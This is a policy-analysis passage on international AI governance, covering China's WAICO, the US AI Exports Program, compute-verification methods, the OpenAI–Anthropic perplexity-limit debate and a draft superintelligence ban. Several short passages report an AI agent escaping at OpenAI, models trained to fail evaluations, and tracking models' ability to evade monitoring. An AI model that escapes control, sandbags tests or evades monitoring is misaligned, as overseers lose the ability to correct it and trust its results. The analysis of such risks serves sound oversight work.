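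SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European standards office in China, lists the founders:

- Asia, including Russia: China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Oman
- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
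- Latin America and the Caribbean: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- Europe: Belarus and Serbia

Eight more countries joined within three weeks: Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Dominica and Georgia. The total had reached 38 by 19 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 have nearly half of the world's population, though about two-fifths of those people live in China. The 37 did not include India, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia. Two of the 37, Kenya and South Africa, also signed the Call for Control of frontier models in September, so membership hasn't stopped countries from working with Western governments on safety.

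The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions and can admit observers and set up working groups, and a Secretariat, which carries the decisions out. SESEC reports that any state may join. WAICO's priorities are building countries' capacity to use AI, matching those that need technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The first two are part of aligning rules between countries, so WAICO could do more than provide aid.

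WAICO is unlikely to police its members. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that membership would place no "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development and would leave it free to cooperate with others. WAICO therefore addresses two of the four commitments in an international framework: distributing benefits and, to some extent, aligning rules. Its agreement mentions safety as an aim, but nothing China has announced would require a member to test a model, report an incident or stop a training run.

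The benefits to members are still vague. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists several promises Xi Jinping made on China's behalf at the opening of the conference on 17 July. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. It would also set up AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, and bring Mazu, its AI-assisted weather warning system, to 30 countries. The training offer averages 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 members if no other countries took any. Training a few dozen well-chosen officials could improve a small country's regulator, but it wouldn't close the country's gap in computing power.

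WAICO is not yet operating. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said that China was the first member to ratify and that it wanted WAICO to concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries. So none of the other 37 members had finished ratifying in the three and a half months after the ceremony, which is normal for a treaty but slower than readers of the announcements might expect.

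Supporters see WAICO as a place where countries without AI industries can be heard. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres, who attended the launch, as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO had the potential to become a leading international institution. Supporters' best argument is that nobody else has offered most of these countries anything comparable, since the UN's fund has a fundraising target but few visible donors.

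Critics disagree about what is wrong with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China wants to make state control of information look normal. He thinks WAICO can do this without replacing any existing body, because training officials and setting technical standards gradually change what governments regard as good practice. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* calls WAICO a bid for a parallel order and notes that no Western country joined.

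Veronika Blablová of CEIAS is more sceptical about the plan's substance. She thinks it mostly groups together things China already does with individual countries, and she sees little information about funding. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through cheap Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China financed ports, railways and power stations abroad.

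Neither reading rules out real benefits. A Belt and Road railway carries passengers whatever the lender's motives were, and a storm warning from Mazu would be as useful in Mozambique as one from a European system. The practical questions are whether members can use other suppliers too, and whether the supply will last. Chatham House mentions reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Restricting downloads would remove much of the appeal of China's offer, and the draft export controls of October suggest that Beijing wants the power to choose who gets what.

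### American AI for export

The United States mainly sells its AI abroad, while China promises to share its own, although the two approaches differ less than this suggests. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications for a particular foreign market. The Commerce Department selects which packages to support, and federal agencies can then help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Buyers still need any export licences American law requires. In February 2026 the administration added a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that sends volunteers to help partner countries use American AI.

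| | World AI Cooperation Organization | American AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|
| Form | International organisation with a founding treaty | National programme under an executive order |
| Main offer | Training, cooperation centres, open-source models | Complete commercial systems, with help to finance them |
| Who pays | China has made the pledges so far; no public budget | Mostly the buyer, sometimes with a federal loan or guarantee |
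| Recipients' formal say | Members can take part through the Council | None beyond negotiating a contract |
| Main risk for recipients | Promises without a budget, and Chinese influence over standards | Debt, and a licence that Washington can withdraw |

A country that buys an American package could get advanced chips on its own soil, which WAICO has not promised to anyone. But the buyer would need money or credit, so the programme suits Gulf states and large middle-income countries better than smaller, poorer countries such as Lesotho. The programme's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce dependence on rivals' technology, and it is not designed to distribute benefits according to need.

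The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models hurt this programme. Blablová thinks such rapid changes in American policy could make China look like the more predictable partner. Stanciuc reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. For a country like Kenya, the best protection against either supplier is the ability to switch, so a demand for exclusivity would weaken that protection even if the American package was better.

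### Access in return for restraint: the pandemic agreement

States have tried to write a similar bargain for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies abroad used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system in which vaccine companies that use its laboratory network pay towards it and promise to share some of their vaccines in the next flu pandemic.

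The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of anything that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that joined the system would sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to make available 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. A company making 3 billion doses in a year, as Pfizer and BioNTech did in 2021, would set aside 600 million, including at least 300 million free.

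The members left the working details to an annex and have disagreed over it ever since. Many African and other developing countries want every user of the material to register and sign a standard contract, so that nobody can use a sequence without giving something in return. They also want benefits between pandemics, such as licences to make vaccines themselves. European countries and others with large drug industries fear that registration would slow research and that strict terms would keep companies from joining. Both sides have a point, since scientists designed the first Covid vaccines from a sequence that anyone could download, but the poorest countries then waited many months for doses.

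Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the assembly gave them up to another year. The agreement can't open for signature until the annex is complete, so a year after its adoption no state could sign it. After it opens, it will still need 60 ratifications. The United States, home to many of the relevant companies, had left the WHO in January.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to trade AI access for restraint, and the AI bargain would be harder in one respect. Drug companies need samples from wherever an outbreak begins, which gives Indonesia or Congo something to withhold. Most countries have no frontier AI programme to give up. They can offer votes, electricity and land for data centres, a refusal to host developers who are avoiding stricter laws, and help catching chip smugglers. These are worth something to the leading states, but probably less than a virus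 sample is worth to a vaccine maker in the first week of a pandemic.

AI is easier in another respect. Under the pandemic agreement, a country shares a sample today in return for doses in an emergency that may be decades away. Access to a model can start when the agreement takes effect and continue month by month while both sides keep their promises, so each side always has something to lose by breaking them. Negotiators could also avoid the mistake of the annex by fixing the amounts before anybody signs. A developer might reserve 1 per cent of its computing time for poorer members, half of it free and half at cost, and the same document would set out the countries' duties.

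### Danger, investment and broken promises

Sharing AI widely might give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. The risk depends on which form of access in the first table a country receives. A developer keeps control of a hosted model that a clinic uses through an account, but not of a downloaded copy. Chips fall in between, because whoever holds them can train or run what they like, but a large cluster is hard to hide. Most of the benefits that poorer countries ask for, such as translation, tutoring and weather forecasts, don't require a model that can hack into banks' computer systems.

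That reply works less well for cybersecurity, where defenders need the same ability as attackers, as European banks found when they asked for Mythos. It also depends on the shared models having decent safeguards, and Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests. Requiring shared models to pass the same tests as models sold in rich countries would add little burden and would answer much of the objection.

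Investors worry that companies will build less if they must give more away. Under the Windfall Clause, a company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would still keep 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit, and would have made nearly all its investments long before it reached that bracket. Cheap access for poor countries threatens investment even less, as long as rich customers pay the full price. Around 2000, HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001, an Indian company offered aid organisations a generic version for $350 a year. Drug companies kept developing new treatments, because Africa had never accounted for more than about 1 per cent of their sales.

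When model weights are free, rich customers can download them too. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, tells CEIAS that open weights are eroding Chinese developers' ability to charge for their work, and that the companies have made almost no visible profit from excellent models. If that continues, the most generous form of sharing may also be the hardest for developers to afford. A framework that relied on open weights would need public money for the next generation of open models.

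The objection best supported by history is that the promised benefits won't arrive. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but didn't reach that figure until 2022. COVAX, the Covid vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and didn't reach its first billion until January 2022, partly because India halted exports from COVAX's largest supplier during its own outbreak. North Korea never received the two reactors it was promised, though it had also broken its side of the deal.

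In each case, the recipient had to wait for a provider that had more urgent needs at home or had changed its mind. Contracts help only a little, since a government can override a company's contract with an export order, as the US government did in June. It is safer to exchange in small steps, so that a country accepts each limit only when the promised chips, money or trained staff arrive, and can suspend the limit if deliveries stop. Chips in the recipient's own data centre are better security than a promise of remote access, and a national testing laboratory is better still, because nobody can take away what its staff know. These benefits also leave the provider with the least control afterwards, so the leading states are likely to offer them last.

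## Checking and enforcing compliance

A country that accepts a limit on AI in return for chips can count the chips when they arrive, but the supplier can't easily see whether the country is keeping to the limit. The supplier can find out only if the two have agreed on something an outsider can measure.

### Choosing a quantity to measure

A promise not to build "dangerous AI" is almost impossible to check, since two honest inspectors could examine the same model and disagree. Arms control treaties often set numerical limits instead. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, which each could estimate from the shock waves. But in the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, partly because American analysts had misjudged how well Soviet rock carried the waves. The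 treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure yields.

There are four main candidates for AI:

| Quantity | Link to danger | What an outsider can see | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rough, and looser every year | Large data centres and their power use | Split the training between sites |
| Number and location of chips | Indirect, since chips only limit the compute available | Factories, shipments and large buildings | Smuggle or hide chips |
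| Evaluation results | Closest | Nothing without access to the model | Test carelessly, or train the model to fail |
| Perplexity | Good for the first stage of training only | Nothing without access to the model | Make the score worse on purpose |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose limits are based on compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that they would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three every year.

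Compute may already be a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The laws in California and New York apply above 10²⁶ operations, so they might not cover such models, depending on how officials add up compute from later rounds of training.

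A limit could instead apply to all the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, but somebody would have to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore anything that uses very little computing power. They concede that counting everything a company does would be simpler and harder to evade, but that would leave the company no spare computing power for safety research.

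Evaluation results come closest to measuring what a treaty is meant to prevent, but they are available only after the model is built. They are also becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A state could also train its model to do badly on the test in order to stay below a threshold.

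### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the negative of the average natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better. A model would score 1.39 if it gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it gave each a probability of one half.

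Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November 2026 and suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit before reaching some milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, roughly where the model gives the correct token an even chance.

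Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty.

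Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the figures:

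| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training, with almost no downside, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its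 ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's record supports the first objection. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. However, loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz also considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

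Davidmanheim also raises a technical problem that is easier to fix. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 98. If one splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 175, they score 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would give them the same score. Inspectors could also choose a text written after both models finished training, so that neither could have memorised it.

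There is no similar fix for a developer that deliberately spoils its own score. Perplexity is therefore most useful among companies that broadly trust one another and want early warning of a jump in ability. A further disadvantage between hostile states is that an inspector would need to run the unfinished model, which is one of a developer's most valuable secrets.

### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

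Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. In the harder version of the two-player game described earlier, a party that keeps the agreement gets 4 and a party that cheats alone gets 5. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and it then pays a penalty F. Its expected payoff from cheating is 5 − dF. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

4 ≥ 5 − dF, or dF ≥ 1.

Inspectors must catch at least one cheat in three if the penalty is 3, but only one in ten if it is 10. If the penalty is below 1, the deal fails even if they catch every cheat.

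False accusations make cheating harder to deter. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party with probability f, its expected payoff falls to 4 − fF, and the condition becomes (d − f)F ≥ 1. With a penalty of 3 and a 10 per cent chance that an honest party is accused, inspectors must catch 43 per cent of cheats instead of 33. A method that catches more violations may therefore deter cheating less if it also raises many false alarms.

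Several weak detection methods can add up to a stronger one. Six methods that each catch 7 per cent of cheats will together catch 35 per cent, provided they fail independently. Inspectors are also more likely to discover a secret project the longer it runs. If they have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it in any one year, they have a 34 per cent chance over four years but less than 3 per cent over three months, which is long enough for a developer with enough chips to train a powerful model.

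Penalties that would work against a great power are much harder to find. The United States, China and Russia can each veto UN Security Council sanctions against them. States can impose sanctions without the council, but Russia went on fighting in Ukraine after Western countries froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022. China can also retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025, China raised its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare-earth metals, and by mid-May both countries had cut their tariffs sharply.

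The most believable penalty is that the other side starts racing too, which lowers the cheater's payoff by 2 a year in the same game. To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch half of all violations if the cheater expects one year of racing, or a quarter if it expects two. Nobody has to vote for this penalty, and the injured party has a strong reason to carry it out, since being careful alone is its worst outcome. But the penalty would do little to deter a state that expected one secret training run to give it a permanent lead, so inspectors would have to find the project before it finished.

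### Methods of checking, from the most ready to the least

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-step scale, from those states could use now to those still speculative. The table adds methods that rely on people and on spying.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
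| Declarations | Large training runs that a party admits to | Whatever the party hides | Few: sites, dates and totals | In use under national laws |
| National intelligence | Large data centres, unusual purchases of chips | Small sites, and what the chips are computing | Potentially anything, without the owner's consent | In use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, banned research | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Whatever the person knows | In use in other fields |
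| Inspection of data centres | Extra chips or false claims at known sites | Unknown sites, and work between visits | Equipment, layout, perhaps customers | Ready, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Chip registers | Chips that disappear or move | Chips sold before the register began, and how owners use them | Who owns how much computing power | Could be ready soon |
| Records of training runs | False claims about a declared run | Runs on undeclared chips | Data, methods and weights, unless a neutral computer checks them | Needs research |
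| Features built into chips | Operations performed, location, tampering | Older chips, and very skilled tampering | Little if the design works | Mostly needs research |

Existing rules on compute depend on figures that developers report themselves. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while because an agent escaped in September. A rival government would have had little evidence of this beyond the company's word. Cloud companies could check some declarations against their bills, which record how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. It was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests that Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work. Customers could also disguise a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations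 by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² with different providers.

Intelligence agencies can find the largest sites by themselves. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw some 40 megawatts, and satellites could detect its cooling equipment and the heat it gives off. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, roughly what a large office building uses. Satellites are therefore less useful for enforcing stricter limits on compute.

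People can reveal activities that satellites cannot detect. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme. Israel then abducted him and imprisoned him for 18 years, so a treaty that relies on whistleblowers has to offer them somewhere safe to go. Interviews pose a similar problem, because an engineer who told foreign inspectors too much could face espionage charges in China or the United States.

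Inspectors could start visiting data centres now if governments let them in. They could count chips, check serial numbers and compare electricity use with the declared work. They couldn't tell from this what the chips were computing, and they would need to know where the data centres are.

A register would help with that by tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so registering new chips is feasible. Servers could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Suppose a chip registered in Singapore has been smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, while a chip still in Singapore could reply in one or two. Ansari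 cites an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Records of training runs are meant to let inspectors check what a developer's chips did. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the order in which it used the data. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for them and checks that the results match. If a developer has falsified 50 of 1,000 intervals, an inspector who repeats 50 has a more than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. This takes 5 per cent of the original computing power, and it reveals the developer's most valuable secrets unless the check runs on a computer that both sides trust. Nobody has yet made such a protocol both secure and efficient. The method also can't detect a second run on chips that the developer never declared.

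The most ambitious idea is to have the chips enforce the rules. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could probably falsify the counts. One proposed design scatters 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, which together take up less than 1 per cent of its area. Each circuit stops working unless it regularly receives a new coded licence. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case. This processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip, and wipes its secrets if anyone opens the case.

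Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be making more of its own chips. Whoever controls the licences could also in effect switch off another country's data centres, and few governments would accept the US having that power. The system could be designed so that several governments must agree before a chip stops working, but nobody has worked this out in detail.

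A chip doesn't have to be completely tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on one chip, but altering thousands by hand would be very slow and would leave traces for inspectors to find. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspection, where a broken seal is evidence in itself. A greater danger is that a government could persuade a manufacturer to build a hidden flaw into every chip.

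Ansari finds that the methods an international treaty needs most are also the least mature. Two reports from July 2025 reach somewhat more hopeful conclusions, though they differ from Ansari mostly in emphasis. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They think these could eventually be enough, but acknowledge that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been rigorously tested. Devices attached from outside could work on chips already in use, so states wouldn't have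 to wait for new hardware. But the calculation above applies to these layers only if they fail independently, and a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply could interfere with several at once.

### A draft ban on superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what strict verification would require. Its aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI systems. It divides training runs by size:

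| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, with all code and data; inspectors must approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to modify a model from before the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because methods keep improving and because they think setting it too high is far more dangerous than setting it too low. A technical body could authorise exceptions for applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

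Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Intelligence agencies and police would search for chips that owners had failed to declare. Groups small enough to be exempt would be too slow to be much use to a cheat, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed above.

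Twenty such groups working together could do it in three months, using about $10 million worth of chips. The draft treats chips networked to work together as one group, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents. The computers in one such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic for an inspector to notice. It is still unclear whether this training method can keep up with the frontier.

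The draft also restricts research, which many scientists would find the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction too but think the limits on chips would fail without it. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three every year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year and two after two years, and by the third year a single chip would be too many. A single discovery can also cut the compute required sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of about seven.

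To check on research, governments would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. They would allow only approved methods in monitored training runs. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is less convincing now than it was in 2025 because, as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who might reveal it.

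Under the draft, the two leading powers, the United States and China, would be the first members of an Executive Council, and inspectors from both would have to approve every monitored run in writing, at the site. Each country would see the other's code and data, though inspectors couldn't take any of it away. This arrangement is realistic, but the consensus rule is a weakness. The council's decisions, including approval of surprise inspections, require consensus, so on the face of it either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would then have to rely on their own spies, whose work the draft explicitly protects.

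Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and it would create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. Countries would keep their chips, so one that withdrew might build a dangerous model before the others could react. The treaty restricts training, so it would be much less effective if existing models became dangerous just by using more time and computing power on each question. They also accept that no government is ready to sign it, and suggest starting with transparency measures and moving towards the full treaty in stages. The early stages would be useful even to people who think a ban lasting decades goes much too far, because every serious limit on AI would need better information about chips.

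### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to prove a violation without inspections. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia faced no penalty.

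States spent several years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the text in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. Both objections had some merit. A laboratory can grow a weapon from a single vial, and much of the equipment needed is also used to make vaccines.

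Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and the convention's own inspectors visit them. A country can cover sensitive equipment during a visit as long as it finds another way to show that it is complying. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

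Inspections worked much less well for chemical weapons that states didn't declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. The organisation's members punished Syria by taking away its vote in 2021. No member has ever demanded a surprise inspection, even when it openly accused another of cheating.

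Chemical weapons are relatively easy to inspect, largely because an army needs tonnes of them. Inspectors could account for the chips in large data centres much as they account for barrels of chemicals. A model's weights are harder to inspect because, like a vial, they take up little space. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on surprise inspections and covered equipment would suit an AI treaty well, but only for the parts of AI that take up a lot of space.

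### What inspectors could check today

Of the four commitments in an international AI framework, distributing benefits is the easiest to verify. A recipient knows whether the money, chips or teachers have arrived, and it can log in to a foreign data centre to see whether the promised computing hours are available. Governments can also check quite easily whether they have aligned their rules, because most laws are public. It is harder to tell whether a government enforces its laws, and impossible for outsiders when the rules are secret, as with the American framework for testing models.

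A government can often confirm that an incident report is true by examining logs or asking the victim. But it has no routine way to discover an incident that a developer did not report, and usually depends on a victim noticing it or an employee disclosing it.

On dual-use risks, states could already verify that a known data centre contains the number of chips its owner declared, and they would probably notice a new site large enough for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. With the developer's cooperation, they could test a particular model's safeguards. They could not yet verify what a foreign data centre is training, rule out a smaller secret project, or confirm that the developer uses the model they tested. They also could not verify that a developer had deleted a dangerous model, because the developer could erase the weights in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere.

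## The argument against a global regime

Some critics object to giving anyone that much power over AI, and better inspections would not reassure them. The US government rejects a global regime on principle. Other critics think a regime would come too early, favour the companies and countries already ahead, hold back useful technology, or fail. All of these objections would matter even if every state were ready to sign.

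### Concentrated power

The argument about power has three premises:

1. A regime that could really stop dangerous AI would need authority to inspect data centres, refuse licences and perhaps shut models down.
2. Voters couldn't remove the people who held this authority, and authoritarian governments could influence them.
3. Misuse of the authority could be as dangerous as the AI it was meant to control.

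Donald Trump relied mainly on the second premise when he spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Griffing's *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (2026) prints a long extract, in which Trump attacks "globalist bureaucrats whom nobody ever elected" and declares that there is no global government. The United States, he said, "totally rejects any attempt to construct a global scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's report, in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), has "globalist scheme" instead of "global scheme". But Trump also said that American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), so he accepts that the US government may have to control American AI.

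Trump's example of overreach was the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, which he accused of secretly setting up a global carbon tax. The example is weak. Member states approved the draft charge in an open vote in April 2025, by 63 to 16. That October, after the United States threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the final decision for a year. The American government had little trouble stopping an international body it disliked, though a small country could not have done the same.

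Michael Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He offered allies a share in the benefits instead. In a speech to the council a year earlier, which the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised, he had rejected UN direction of American AI policy. His reason was that heavy regulation encourages centralisation and makes rulers more likely to use AI for tyranny.

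The economist Bryan Caplan made a more general version of this argument in 2008. Dictatorships have often weakened when their citizens could see people living better abroad, and under a world government there would be no other countries to compare with. There is also evidence that authoritarian states can steer international bodies. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

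Governments that want oversight reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN. Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, pointed out that the companies' leaders had just told the Security Council not to leave the problem to them. Xinhua reported that Yoshua Bengio, at the same meeting, named concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI. He therefore considers it a reason for international cooperation.

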